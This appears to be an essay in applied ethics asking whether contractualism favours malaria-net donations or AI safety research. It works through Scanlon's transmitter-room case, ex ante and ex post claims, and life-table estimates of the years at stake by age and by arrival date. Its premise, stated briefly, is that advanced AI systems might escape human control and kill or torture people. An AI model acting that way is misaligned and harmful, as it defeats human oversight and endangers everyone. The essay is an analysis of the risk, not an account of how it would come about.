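# Probability, Timing and Age: When the Risk of Death from AI Outweighs Claims to Global Health Aid

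## How non-aggregative ethics compares one person's claim with another's

A donor with a fixed sum can spend it on bed nets, which protect young children from malaria, or on AI safety research, which aims to lower the chance that advanced AI systems escape human control and kill most or all of humanity. People usually compare such options by adding up the lives each might save, multiplying that total by its probability, and funding the option with the higher result. AI safety research does very well on this method because the catastrophe could kill everyone alive and prevent all future births. Even a tiny cut in its probability therefore amounts to an enormous number of lives.

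Some moral philosophers think it is a mistake to add up gains across people. On their view, called non-aggregative, a choice between helping different people depends on what each person stands to gain or lose, and small gains to many people do not combine into one big reason. Under such a theory, the donor compares one child who might get a net with one person whom the research might protect, and asks whose reason to want the money is stronger. *If contractualism, then AMF*, a post by Rethink Priorities, a research group that studies priorities in philanthropy, favors malaria aid, with an exception for AI risk that is large enough. (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies nets.) How large and how soon the risk must be can be calculated, but only with a theory of what to compare.

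### Contractualism and the Transmitter Room

The best-known non-aggregative theory is contractualism, which the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. On his account, an act is wrong if one cannot justify it to each person it affects, and the test is whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* breaks the test into steps, starting with two rival principles, one that permits some way of acting and one that forbids it. The first step is to work out how each person's life would go if people generally adopted each principle. Anyone whose life goes worse under a principle has an objection to it, and the heavier the burden, the stronger the objection. The next step is to compare the strongest objection to each principle. No one can reasonably reject the principle that faces the weaker of the two.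 For example, if a prank mildly amuses the pranksters but wears down a victim who meets it every day, the victim's objection to allowing it is stronger than any prankster's objection to a ban.

Under the individualist restriction, a person may object to a principle only on the basis of what it would do to her, such as its effects on her body or her control over her own life. She may not cite the burdens it would place on four other people, because those burdens do not happen to her. This rules out adding up different people's claims. The restriction draws on John Rawls's objection that utilitarianism, the view that one ought to produce the greatest total of well-being, ignores the fact that people are separate. No one experiences the sum of a thousand people's small annoyances, so no one can cite that sum as a harm they suffered.

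Scanlon's own example is an accident at a television station. Equipment has fallen on the arm of Jones, who is in the transmitter room. His hand is crushed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks, though the injury will not get worse if he waits. Freeing him now would mean switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left to run. With enough viewers, their total lost enjoyment would exceed Jones's pain, and a utilitarian would have to leave him there until the match ended. Scanlon would free him at once, because each viewer can complain only of missing fifteen minutes of football, while Jones can complain of an hour of agony. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the passage and doubts that most people would agree. Rethink Priorities knows of no contractualist who would leave Jones there.

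### Pairwise comparison and partial aggregation

A claim is a person's reason to want one option chosen over another. The more that option would do for the person, the stronger the claim. Pairwise comparison means comparing people's claims two at a time, without ever adding claims together. The method selects the option that satisfies the strongest single claim.

Derek Parfit, a philosopher who urged Scanlon to give up the individualist restriction, built cases that show how far pairwise comparison departs from adding up claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* reproduces several. In one, a person named Blue faces 100 days of pain, some number of other people face 10 days each, and one can treat either Blue or all the others. A utilitarian treats the others if there are more than ten of them. Pairwise comparison sets Blue's 100 days against one other person's 10,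 so Blue gets the treatment even if there are a million others. Many people like that result, but they like pairwise comparison less in a second case. Everyone will die at 30 unless someone steps in, and the choice is between letting Blue alone live to 70 and letting Blue and a million others live to 35. Blue still has the strongest claim, but Parfit thought it clearly false that Blue should get the extra decades. That case is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to compare malaria aid with AI safety by pairs, because those claims are also to years of life and one side has vastly more claimants.

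Equal claims raise a different problem. A lifeguard can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers both, with five swimmers on the first and one on the second. Each of the six will die if not rescued, so comparing their claims in pairs gives only ties, which seems to support tossing a coin. Scanlon argued in 1998 that the lifeguard should go to the five, because one claim on each side cancels out and the other four swimmers could complain that a coin toss treats them as if they were not there.

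If that argument works for equal claims, it is hard to limit it to equal claims. Rethink Priorities describes a choice between saving a woman, Nora, from death and saving other people from permanent paraplegia. If there is only one other person, we should save Nora. But each further person can make the swimmer's complaint that their presence ought to change something, and if there are enough of them, the right act is to prevent the paraplegia. If the others faced paper cuts instead, we should save Nora however many of them there were. This is partial aggregation, the view that one may add claims together only if each is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim.

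The same reasoning applies to risks. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 strangers have a 1% chance each, and one can remove either Amy's risk or all of theirs. Adding up the risks favours the strangers four to one, since they face two expected deaths and Amy half a death. Rethink Priorities thinks Amy's claim probably still wins, because a 1% risk compares with a 50% risk roughly as fifteen minutes of football compare with Jones's shocks. But if the choice were between Amy and 1,000 people with a 49% risk each, a contractualist could decide by the number of people at risk. A smaller risk becomes too small to count at some point between these two cases, and there is no agreed way to find that point.

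Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes a 2002 reply in which Scanlon called his treatment of aggregation the "least satisfactory" part of his book. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, goes further and calls the outright bar on adding claims a mistake. On his revised account, a person who objects to a principle has to weigh her reason against all the opposing reasons, not only the strongest. The lone swimmer's claim balances that of one swimmer on the other rock, and the remaining claims make his objection unreasonable. Jones still comes before the football, now because reasons add up only when they are relevant to the decision at hand, and a stranger's momentary enjoyment is not relevant to whether one should relieve great pain. The viewers' interest in the match and their number do count when the company picks a time for routine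 maintenance. Scanlon admits that he has no general account of relevance, but says it depends on the relation between the people involved as well as on how serious each interest is.

A comparison of malaria aid with AI safety therefore has to begin with the strongest single claim on each side, whichever of these views is right. Strict pairwise comparison decides between the two causes on those claims alone. Partial aggregation uses them to decide whether the number of claims on each side also matters. If it does, it heavily favours AI safety, because a catastrophe that threatens everyone gives about eight billion living people a claim.

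### Claims before and after the outcome is known

Nobody knows in advance which child a net will save or whether an AI catastrophe will happen. So a contractualist has to decide whether a claim belongs to a person because of their prospects beforehand or to whoever turns out to suffer. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) discusses a case by the philosopher Michael Otsuka in which these two views give different answers. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is approaching, and the government has two ways to prevent millions of deaths. Under the first, a Florida man, Bob Johnson, is certain to lose his leg. The second puts forty million Californians under a giant roulette wheel in the sky, whose ball will fall on exactly one of them and kill that person.

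An ex ante claim is based on how an act changes a person's prospects before the outcome is known. If the wheel spins, each Californian faces a one in forty million chance of death, about the risk people accept when they cross a road. If it doesn't, Bob is certain to lose a leg. His claim is much stronger, so the wheel should spin. An ex post claim belongs to whoever would end up harmed. Spinning the wheel will kill one Californian, and a life outweighs a leg, so on this view Bob must lose his leg. Now replace the wheel with forty million separate guns, one aimed at each Californian, each with a one in forty million chance of firing. The ex ante claims stay the same, but the chance that anyone dies falls from certainty to about 63%. On the version of the ex post view that Steuwer thinks its defenders should adopt, the victim's claim shrinks to match, because there may be no victim.

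Otsuka's intuition is that Bob should lose his leg in the wheel case, and many readers will share it. But the ex post view has trouble with ordinary risks. Even careful driving in a large city will eventually kill a pedestrian, whose claim, judged afterwards, would be strong enough to forbid all driving. Mass vaccination faces the same objection if the vaccine gravely harms a few recipients, although being vaccinated may well be in everyone's interest beforehand. Scanlon favoured ex post claims in 1998, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists, including Scanlon, have since moved to ex ante claims or a mixture. The ex ante view has problems too. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, tests it on choices between helping the people most at risk and saving the greater number, and concludes that it captures many of our intuitions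 there but perhaps cannot fit all of them.

The calculations below use ex ante claims, because these change with a person's own age and risk. An ex post claim belongs to "whoever is harmed", who has no particular age until the outcome determines who that is. Ex post claims would probably put malaria aid further ahead than it is here. A large enough net programme will almost certainly save some child, and ex post that child's claim has nearly full strength, while an AI safety grant will most probably change nothing for anyone. Ex ante, the nets give each of many children only a small chance of being saved, so each child's claim is much weaker.

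### Living claimants and the life table

Contractualists can have duties to people who do not exist yet. For example, someone who builds a power plant that will leak radiation in a century must be able to justify it to the people who will live beside it. Extinction is different because it would leave no future people who could object that the present generation let it happen. The people who would otherwise have lived have only minute ex ante claims, because each of them is very unlikely ever to exist. Rethink Priorities estimates that a man produces 2 trillion sperm in his life and that a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so a single couple has hundreds of quadrillions of possible children. Each possible person's claim is minute even if future people matter as much as present people, because it must still be discounted for the chance that the person is never born. A non-aggregative view cannot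 add these claims together to make up for the discount.

People alive today have the strongest claims on the side of AI safety, because their claims are not discounted for the chance that they will never exist. They still face a smaller discount, because they may die of something else before the catastrophe comes.

That chance can be calculated from a life table, which statistical offices and health agencies publish for most countries. The table starts with an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns and applies the observed death rate at each age in turn to show how many are still alive at each birthday. If 99,000 reach the age of 20 and 88,000 reach 60, a person of 20 has a chance of 88 in 99, or about 89%, of living to 60. The table also gives remaining life expectancy at each age, which is the total number of years that the people alive at that age go on to live, divided by the number of those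 people. A person of 80 can still expect to live for some years even where life expectancy at birth is below 80, because the average at birth includes everyone who died young. Most tables apply the death rates of a single recent year to a whole lifetime, so they leave out any future gain from better medicine.

A living person's claim to AI safety work then depends on four inputs: the probability of an AI catastrophe, the year it would strike, the person's age, and the number of percentage points by which the work reduces their probability of death. Age affects both the chance of living to that year and the number of years the person would have had afterwards. Research cannot remove more risk than the person faced to begin with, so a low probability or a distant date limits the claim however good the research is. The child's claim to a net has the same form, except that the danger is death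 from malaria and is already present.

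## Why the published arguments favour malaria aid, and the exception they allow

Two sets of writings compare health aid with preventing catastrophes on these terms. The Rethink Priorities post, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, works with ex ante claims. Emma Curran, a philosopher at Oxford, has used both ex ante and ex post claims to argue against longtermism, the view that we do the most good by improving the prospects of people in the very far future. All three think the money should go to people in serious danger now, because preventing catastrophes lowers any one person's chance of death by too little to give that person a strong claim. The size of that reduction is a question of fact, and it may differ between AI and asteroids.

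### From Jones's shocks to bed nets

Rethink Priorities imagines a donor who can either pay for a large number of malaria nets or support an organisation that will very slightly lower the chance of human extinction, for example from an asteroid. Fischer and his co-author leave open whether donors have any duty to give. If donors do have one, the argument for nets has three steps.

The argument starts with harms that are certain to happen unless someone prevents them. A contractualist would free Jones from his electric shocks even though millions of viewers would then miss part of a match. Buying nets is easier to justify, because the donor takes nothing away from anyone and only leaves some tiny harms unprevented. So anyone who would free Jones should also prevent a few grave harms rather than a far larger number of tiny ones. Partial aggregation is compatible with this step.

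The next step, from certain harms to risks of harm, rests on the case of Amy and the 200 strangers. If two people would lose equally much by dying, the one whose chance of death falls further has the stronger ex ante claim, so Amy's is fifty times as strong as any stranger's. The argument treats the strangers like the football viewers. This is its weakest step, because missing a few minutes of football is trivial, while most people would pay a great deal to escape a 1% chance of dying within the hour. Amy's claim wins any strict pairwise comparison, but under partial aggregation one could reasonably hold that the strangers' claims count.

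The last step applies this to the two donations. Giving to a bed net charity lowers several people's chance of dying of malaria, while giving to extinction prevention lowers everyone's chance of death by a tiny amount. Dying in a catastrophe is about as bad for the person who dies as dying of malaria, however much worse the catastrophe is overall. On this view, someone at risk of malaria therefore has the strongest claim.

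That conclusion is too quick, because donors do not give nets to children who would otherwise certainly die. Rethink Priorities compares the donation to picking people at random in some region and giving each a net. The authors grant that any particular poor child may be very unlikely to die of malaria, but reply that the probability of making a difference is "quite high". This is true of the programme as a whole, because enough nets will almost certainly save some child's life. But on the ex ante view, which the authors adopt, each child's claim depends only on how much a net lowers her own chance of death, and that reduction is small too. The choice is therefore between two small reductions in individual risk, and nobody on either side is in Amy's position.

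### What Rethink Priorities concedes about AI

One objection is that AI may be a much bigger threat than asteroids, and one that we can do more about. In that case living people could have substantial claims to protection from it. Rethink Priorities accepts this, writing that if extinction is probable enough and the donor can make a large enough difference, work to prevent it "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism".

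They make this concession only for AI. For other threats they rely on Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies extinction risks. He puts the risk of extinction from an asteroid at one in a million, and the largest human-made threat apart from AI at one in thirty. The authors add that people commonly assume that prevention efforts might lower the risk by one basis point, and they multiply these figures together. The multiplication makes sense only if a basis point here means one ten-thousandth of the existing risk. A threat of one in thirty then falls by 1 in 300,000. If the efforts instead lower the probability itself by 0.01 percentage points, the fall is 1 in 10,000, or thirty times as much, and multiplying by the starting risk discounts the benefit twice. (The asteroid risk could not fall by that much, as it is only a hundredth of a basis point to begin with.)

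The concession comes with three caveats:

- Extinction has to be likely enough to strike people who are alive now. Otherwise the only claimants are people who will probably never exist.
- A cut of one basis point means a steep discount. A person whose risk falls by 0.01 percentage points gains one ten-thousandth of what a person saved from certain death gains.
- People disagree enormously about the odds of an AI-related extinction in the next several decades. The authors cite an essay contest on AI forecasts held by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and note that many estimates are quite low. They doubt that most people hold views on which safety work would win.

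The caveat about living people is sound, since a catastrophe in 2200 would kill nobody alive today. The basis point is only an assumption about how well the work goes, and someone who expects ten basis points gets a claim ten times as strong. Disagreement among experts matters less than the authors suggest. If half the experts put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the other half at 20%, someone who trusts both halves equally should use about 10%, a hundred times the lower estimate. The claim can therefore be strong even if many estimates are low, provided that some of the others are high.

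When readers pressed him on AI, Fischer said he was pessimistic about our ability to reduce the risk and so expected the numbers to favour malaria aid. He added that safety work might sometimes make things worse, which should push even mildly risk-averse people towards the nets. One reader had pointed out that the result also depends on the amount of money. More money for nets protects more children but lowers each child's risk by about as much as before, so the strongest claim to a net hardly changes, whereas more money for AI safety can further lower a risk that everyone shares, which strengthens every living person's claim. A grant of $100,000 pays about two people for a year and can hardly reduce that risk, but $100 million a year over several years might. Fischer agreed that these were the probabilities that mattered.

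There may be a further exception for fates worse than death. Rethink Priorities compares two people we could help. One has a 0.02% chance of being tortured for fifty years and then dying, which we could cut to 0.01%. The other has a 20% chance of dying now, which we could cut to 10%. Its researchers find it plausible that the first person has the stronger claim, although the second person's risk would fall by a thousand times as much. They still don't think this favours work against AI systems that might torture people, because they consider that outcome very improbable. They also doubt that a contractualist would accept that a bad enough outcome can make up for any degree of improbability, since someone would have to explain the choice to a child who then caught malaria. But if we ignore very small probabilities, that could also rule out claims based on a small cut in the risk of AI catastrophe,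 and perhaps some of the claims to nets.

### Arthur's donation and the sacrifice test

The central example in Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), called Catastrophic Risk, involves AI. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay to treat ten patients, who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it, or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and funding the research would lower that risk to five in ten million.

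The research saves fifty lives in expectation and helping the patients saves ten, so adding up the lives saved favours the research. But pairwise comparison favours the patients, because a patient's chance of death falls by almost 100 percentage points and a citizen's by 0.00005 percentage points, which makes the patient's claim about two million times as strong.

Under partial aggregation, the citizens' claims might still prevail through their number if they were strong enough to count. Curran argues that they are not, using what she calls the sacrifice test, which builds on an idea of the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. People may give their own lives and well-being some priority, which is why nobody has to die to save a stranger. But that priority has limits, and it would be wrong to let someone die to avoid a sore throat. If it would be wrong to put my own interest first, it would also be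 wrong to press it as a claim that could deprive the other person of help. So my claim to avoid a harm counts against another person's claim to avoid a greater harm only if I would be permitted to let her suffer the greater harm to avoid mine.

Curran applies the test to risks with a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. Nobody else is around, and she will probably suffocate without him. He can see no vehicles, but the road is fairly dangerous and has poor visibility, so there is a very small chance that one will appear and kill him. Most people would say that Harry must cross. If so, the claim to avoid a tiny risk of death does not count against the claim to avoid a large one, and the claims of the 100 million citizens are excluded. Curran notes that some people react differently when the same trade-off is presented as an abstract lottery. She thinks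 that everyday cases should carry more weight, especially for a theory meant to guide practice.

Risky Rescue settles the question only for risks about as small as Harry's. If crossing that road killed one in ten people, few would blame him for staying put, and the claim to avoid a risk of that size would pass the test. The size of the child's benefit also matters. If Harry could lower her chance of dying by only half a percentage point, he might reasonably refuse to run even a fairly small risk. Giving a child a bed net is more like this small benefit than like Arthur's treatment, because most children who receive a net would have survived without it. Under the test, claims to AI safety may therefore count against claims to nets, even though they don't count against the claims of dying patients.

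Curran's ex post argument is that an AI catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or no one, so Arthur can't appeal to fifty expected victims, only to 100 million possible ones whose claims are each discounted by 99.99995%. Any dying patient's claim is far stronger than each of these, and Arthur may not add the discounted claims together, because he could not honestly tell the patients that he expected to save anyone by letting them die.

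### Whether a high starting risk makes a difference

One might object that Curran's argument depends on the small risk she gives Arthur's country. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022), an earlier version of the paper, did not address this objection. In the 2025 version, she replies that a high starting risk would change nothing. In her view, the claims are weak mainly because we have so little control over the very far future that we can lower the risk only by a tiny amount. She allows that some measures, such as leaving money in trust, may reach future people quite reliably, and that people who face a very large risk have poor prospects, which might give extra weight to even a small improvement for them.

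Curran is right that the claim depends on how much the risk falls. The table below shows how that fall depends on the starting risk and the share of it that the work removes. The last three rows are invented for illustration.

| Starting risk | Share of it removed | Fall in each person's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (Arthur's country) | One half | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| 1 in 30 (Ord's largest human-made threat apart from AI) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
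| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | One half | 1 in 20 |

Someone facing a 50% risk and someone facing a 10% risk have equally strong claims if the work reduces each person's risk by one basis point. But the work can't remove more risk than there is at the start, and this limit makes the claims weak in Arthur's case. His donation halves the risk, which is a remarkable success for one philanthropist, but each citizen gains almost nothing because the risk was already tiny. If he halved a 10% risk instead, each citizen's claim would be 100,000 times as strong, though a dying patient's claim would still be about twenty times stronger than that. So her own example does not fit her explanation that the claims are weak because we lack control over the future, since Arthur has a great deal of control.

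Her explanation fits people in the very far future, since nobody can say with any confidence what a grant made today will do for someone born 100,000 years from now. But the exception that Rethink Priorities allows concerns people alive today and a catastrophe that may come within decades. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, grants that we can perhaps make reasonable estimates of the effects of our actions over "a few decades, or hundred years". Even Arthur's citizens, whom she uses to stand in for far-future people, face the catastrophe within their own lifetimes. Her reason for expecting tiny reductions therefore does not apply to an AI catastrophe in, say, the 2030s.

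The reduction may still be tiny for other reasons. Researchers may be working on the wrong problems, or the outcome may depend on a few companies and governments that ignore the researchers' findings. These reasons need evidence about AI, and the distance of the far future does not support them.

Curran draws a similar line when she discusses natural disasters. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city, and an engineering project would remove the danger. The same money could instead save Donald, who will otherwise die of an illness. Ex ante, Donald's claim is about two thousand times as strong as any resident's, so contractualists seem to have to save him and leave the city at risk, which Curran calls a hard bullet to bite. Her solution relies on ex post claims. We know that earthquake-resistant buildings and evacuation plans work, so the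 only reason any one such measure is unlikely to save lives is that a disaster is unlikely at any given time. Over a longer period, a disaster becomes more likely, and so the measure is more likely to save someone. Looking further ahead does not help with far-future catastrophes, because we are unsure whether our measures against them work at all.

AI safety research falls somewhere between these two. The danger may be close, as a volcano's can be, but no method for keeping very capable AI systems under control is as well proven as earthquake-resistant building. The distinction makes no difference to ex ante claims, which depend on how much a person's risk falls. A small reduction counts the same whether it is small because the disaster is unlikely or because the remedy is unreliable.

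Curran writes that her argument holds whatever the starting risk, while Rethink Priorities writes that extinction has to be probable enough. Both can be right, because a high starting risk is necessary for a strong claim but does not guarantee one. Curran's arguments are about what we owe to future people, and she says they do not affect the prudential reasons we may have for preventing a catastrophe. They do not rule out a strong claim for a living person whose risk the work would lower substantially.

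In *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, Moreno (2022) also has a philanthropist choose between malaria nets and research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. She adopts a stricter view than most contractualists, on which the number of people affected never matters. She points out that misaligned AI may never affect anyone alive today, and will certainly not affect the people who would die of malaria within the next year without a net. Yet she concludes that this view favours a "near- to medium-term focus", which could include preventing a catastrophe that could kill people now living. Her doubt that misaligned AI will affect anyone alive today matters less the sooner one expects AI to become dangerous.

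### The two missiles

Critics of the Rethink Priorities post also attacked the ex ante view itself. One asked readers to imagine two missiles circling the earth, only one of which we can shoot down. The first will certainly kill one man alone in a field. The second will kill a thousand people in big cities, but nobody can know which thousand. The man has a claim to be saved from certain death, while each city dweller has only a tiny chance of being killed and therefore a tiny claim. On the ex ante view, we should save the man and let the thousand die, even if the second missile were going to kill a billion. The critic knew of no one willing to accept this conclusion and thought it was reason enough to reject the view. He said the view's defenders usually retreat to the position that ex ante claims are one kind of reason among several.

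Another critic used a similar case against nets. Mary has a rare disease that will kill her, and curing her costs a billion dollars, or about $3 for each American. Her claim to live is much stronger than any taxpayer's claim to keep $3, so it seems that everyone must pay. But $3 is also roughly the price of a net, which lowers one child's chance of death by a fraction of a percentage point. Mary's claim is therefore stronger than each child's as well, although spending the billion dollars on nets would save a great many lives. On this reasoning, contractualists should fund very expensive treatments for known patients and not the Against Malaria Foundation.

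Fischer gave two answers to this. The first was that claims to avoid death are relevant to each other however small the risks, so the children's claims add up and outweigh Mary's. That answer undermines the case against AI safety, because the claims of eight billion people then add up too. Reducing a risk that threatens all of them by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Curran's sacrifice test avoids this result by excluding claims based on tiny risks, but it would also exclude the children's claims when they compete with Mary's. Fischer's second answer was to compare only the options that a philanthropist takes seriously, which may not include Mary's cure.

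He conceded that the missile problem was bad but said it was not a dealbreaker, since every moral theory has terrible implications somewhere, and people who insist on perfect consistency end up accepting conclusions he finds horrifying. He thinks the ex ante theory captures a compelling thought, that we should protect those we know to be most vulnerable, and he keeps it as one theory among several. He also pointed out that Curran reaches the same result from ex post claims. The post was meant to show only that anyone who gives such theories some credence should probably not spend everything on preventing extinction.

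The missile case is a serious problem for the ex ante view in general, but it has less bearing on the choice between nets and AI safety, because neither option involves anyone like the man in the field. A net programme and a safety grant both slightly reduce the risk to many people, and nobody can tell in advance which of them will be saved. The closest match would be a child whom doctors know to be immunocompromised. Malaria is far more dangerous for that child than for other children, so the child's claim to a net is correspondingly stronger.

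## How age and arrival date determine the years of life at stake

The number of years of life a person would lose in an AI catastrophe depends on her age and on when it happens. If it happened today, a 5-year-old would lose far more years than an 80-year-old. If it happened in fifty years, today's 80-year-olds would have died of something else, and today's 5-year-olds would be 55. Whether lost years are the right measure of a person's claim is a separate moral question.

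### From a life table to years at stake

Let *a* be a person's age now and *T* the number of years until the catastrophe. The years she can expect to live after that date, if there is no catastrophe, are

R(a, T) = [S(a + T) / S(a)] × e(a + T)

S(x) is the share of newborns who live to age x, and e(x) is remaining life expectancy at that age. The fraction in brackets is her chance of living through the next T years. R(a, T) is the number of years she has at stake.

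A 35-year-old would be 60 if a catastrophe struck 25 years from now. The statistics website GeoRank publishes a world life table for 2026 that uses the UN Population Division's current population estimates, *World Population Prospects 2024*. Of every 1,000 newborns in the table, 931 reach 35 and 831 reach 60, so a 35-year-old has an 89.3% chance (831/931) of reaching 60. People who reach 60 live another 21.7 years on average. The 35-year-old therefore has 0.893 × 21.7, or 19.4, years of life at stake.

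Subtraction gives the same answer. A 35-year-old has 43.4 years left on average and can expect to live about 24.0 of the next 25, since she may die in that time. A catastrophe that arrives in 25 years can take only the years after that, which average 43.4 minus 24.0, or 19.4.

If AI safety research lowers the probability of this catastrophe by an amount *d*, it gives the 35-year-old a claim worth d × R(a, T) years. When d is one basis point, or 0.0001, her claim is worth 0.0019 years, about 17 hours. Those 17 hours are the average value of a 1 in 10,000 chance that the research saves all her years after the age of 60.

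R(a, T) already includes the chance that she dies of something else first. Because that chance is 10.7%, her own risk of being killed by the catastrophe falls by only 0.89 of a basis point. Her expected gain is d times 19.4 years, or equivalently 0.89 of a basis point times the 21.7 years she would have left at 60. Multiplying 0.89 of a basis point by 19.4 years would count the chance of an earlier death twice.

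### Six ages and four dates

The table below repeats the calculation for other ages and dates, using the same life table for men and women combined. The column for today shows ordinary remaining life expectancy, the years a person would lose if the catastrophe happened today. Rounding in the source can shift a figure by about a tenth of a year.

| Age now | Today | In 2 years | In 10 years | In 25 years | In 50 years |
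|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71.4 | 69.5 | 61.5 | 46.7 | 23.2 |
| 20 | 57.3 | 55.3 | 47.3 | 32.7 | 10.8 |
| 35 | 43.4 | 41.4 | 33.5 | 19.4 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 20.2 | 7.8 | under 0.1 |
| 65 | 17.9 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 80 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 | under 0.1 | 0 |

Reducing the risk by one basis point is worth about two and a half days of life to a 5-year-old if the catastrophe is two years away, and about an hour and a half to an 80-year-old if it is ten years away.

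People's age on the arrival date matters much more than their age now. A 20-year-old facing a catastrophe in 25 years and a 35-year-old facing one in 10 years would both be 45 when it came, and they have nearly the same number of years at stake, 32.7 and 33.5. The 20-year-old has slightly fewer because they would be exposed to other causes of death for 15 more years before the catastrophe. A distant catastrophe can therefore put more years at stake for a child than a near one does for an adult. A 5-year-old has 23.2 years at stake in a catastrophe 50 years away, while a 50-year-old has 20.2 at stake in one 10 years away.

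The further off the catastrophe is, the weaker everyone's claim, but older people's claims weaken much faster. A 5-year-old has about four times as many years of life at stake as a 65-year-old if the catastrophe is two years away, about seven times as many if it is ten years away, and about 44 times as many if it is 25 years away. An older person's claim to AI safety work therefore depends almost entirely on the chance that the catastrophe comes soon. Moving the date from two years away to 25 weakens a young child's claim by only a third, so the work would have to reduce the probability of catastrophe by one and a half times as much to give the child an equally strong claim at the later date.

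The calculation assumes that the research prevents the catastrophe for good, but it might only postpone it, for instance by making one generation of AI systems safe and leaving the next one dangerous. The gain is then the difference between the columns for the two arrival dates. Postponing a catastrophe that is certain to happen from ten years away to 25 would give a 65-year-old 7.8 more years, which is 88% of what she would gain from full prevention. A 5-year-old would gain 14.8 years, or 24% of the gain from full prevention. Older people should therefore care much less than children about whether a safety measure lasts.

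### When nobody knows the date

Forecasters do not agree on a single arrival date, and most of them would not bet everything on one. With several possible dates, a person's years at stake are the average over those dates, each weighted by its probability:

R(a) = p₁ × R(a, T₁) + p₂ × R(a, T₂) + …

The weights here add up to one because they give the probability of each possible date for the catastrophe, assuming it happens. The forecast separately accounts for the chance that it never does.

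Suppose all four dates in the table are equally likely. The 35-year-old's years at stake are then the average of 41.4, 33.5, 19.4 and 2.3, which is 24.1. Calculating her years at stake for the average date alone, just under 22 years away, gives a slightly lower figure of 22.3. This shortcut is even closer for a 5-year-old, giving 49.9 years against a true average of 50.2, but it is much too low for a 65-year-old, giving 2.0 years against 6.5. An 80-year-old has 2.1 years at stake on average, but almost none at the average date, when she would be over 100.

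Using the average arrival date always understates the years of life at stake, because those years fall quickly as the date moves later and then level off at zero. A possible catastrophe fifty years away raises the average date, but it doesn't offset the years that would be lost to one two years away. For the 65-year-old, the one-in-four chance of a catastrophe within two years accounts for over 60% of the total years at stake. Reporting only a mean or median arrival year leaves out the chance of an early date, which is most of what matters to older people.

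The right weights also depend on what the research can change. If its results take ten years to become useful, it cannot prevent a catastrophe in two. Suppose it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by the same amount at 25 years and at 50, and does nothing about earlier dates. The 35-year-old's claim then rests on an average of 10.8 years instead of 24.1, and the 65-year-old's on about half a year. The 5-year-old still has an average of 34.9. So someone could reasonably believe that AI will probably arrive soon and that slow-moving research still gives older people hardly any claim. In general, the strength of a person's claim is the reduction in probability at each date multiplied by the years she has at stake at that date, added up over all the dates. This is not the kind of aggregation that contractualists reject, since all of the benefit goes to one person.

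### How old the living are

The world's population is about 8.3 billion. Chamie (2026), in *Population Age Structures of Countries*, puts the median age at about 31, up from 22 in 1950, and reports a projection of 36 for 2050. Based on the five-year age groups in Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*, which uses the UN's 2026 projection, 39.7% of people are under 25, 47% are under 30, and 10.6% are 65 or over. People 65 or over now outnumber children aged 5 and under, according to the US Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026).

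Their share of the years at stake is much smaller than their share of the population. The next table multiplies the number of people in each age group by the years at stake for someone in the middle of that group, using the world life table for everyone.

| Arrival date | Average years at stake per living person | Share belonging to people under 30 | Share belonging to people 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
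| In 2 years | 43 | 66% | 2.5% |
| In 10 years | 35 | 70% | 1.3% |
| In 25 years | 23 | 78% | 0.1% |
| In 50 years | 7.5 | 95% | 0% |

Even if a catastrophe were two years away, people now under 30 would account for two-thirds of the years of life at stake. If it were fifty years away, they would account for nearly all of them, because few people now over 30 would live long past that date.

How much these shares matter depends on the moral theory. Someone who adds up claims will care about the total, which with ten years to go is about 290 billion years for everyone alive. One basis point of risk reduction is worth 29 million of those years, as much as saving about 400,000 young children from certain death. Under strict pairwise comparison, only the person with the most years at stake counts. In the world table that person is a child who has just turned one, with 74.7 years left. A newborn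 has slightly fewer, 73.8, because 2.6% of babies die in their first year.

The shares slightly overstate how many of the years at stake belong to the young. The UN Population Division's *World Population Highlights 2026* (2026) counts 1.3 billion people aged 15 to 24, of whom 59% live in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. Death rates there are higher than average, so these young people have fewer years left than the world table implies. The calculation also leaves out children not yet born, who are not living claimants today. The 642 million children now under five suggest roughly 130 million births a year. At that rate, about three billion more people would be born before a catastrophe 25 years from now, and they would have the most years left to lose.

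Bostrom (2026) uses a simpler estimate in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which examines when to build very advanced AI from a person-affecting view, counting only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. He puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years by subtracting the world's median age from life expectancy at birth and rounding. The age-by-age calculation gives about 45. His estimate is lower mainly because it starts from life expectancy at birth, whereas a person who has reached 31 can expect to live to 78.

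Bostrom's basic model also gives everyone the same constant death rate before advanced AI arrives. If people have 40 years left on average, that rate is 2.5% a year, and the years at stake are about 38, 31, 21 and 11 at the four dates. These averages are reasonable if AI arrives within 25 years but too high if it arrives in 50. They don't apply to any particular person, because the real annual chance of dying is 0.16% at age 30 and 5.9% at age 80. An average is enough for a theory that adds up years across people, but comparing individual people's claims requires each person's age.

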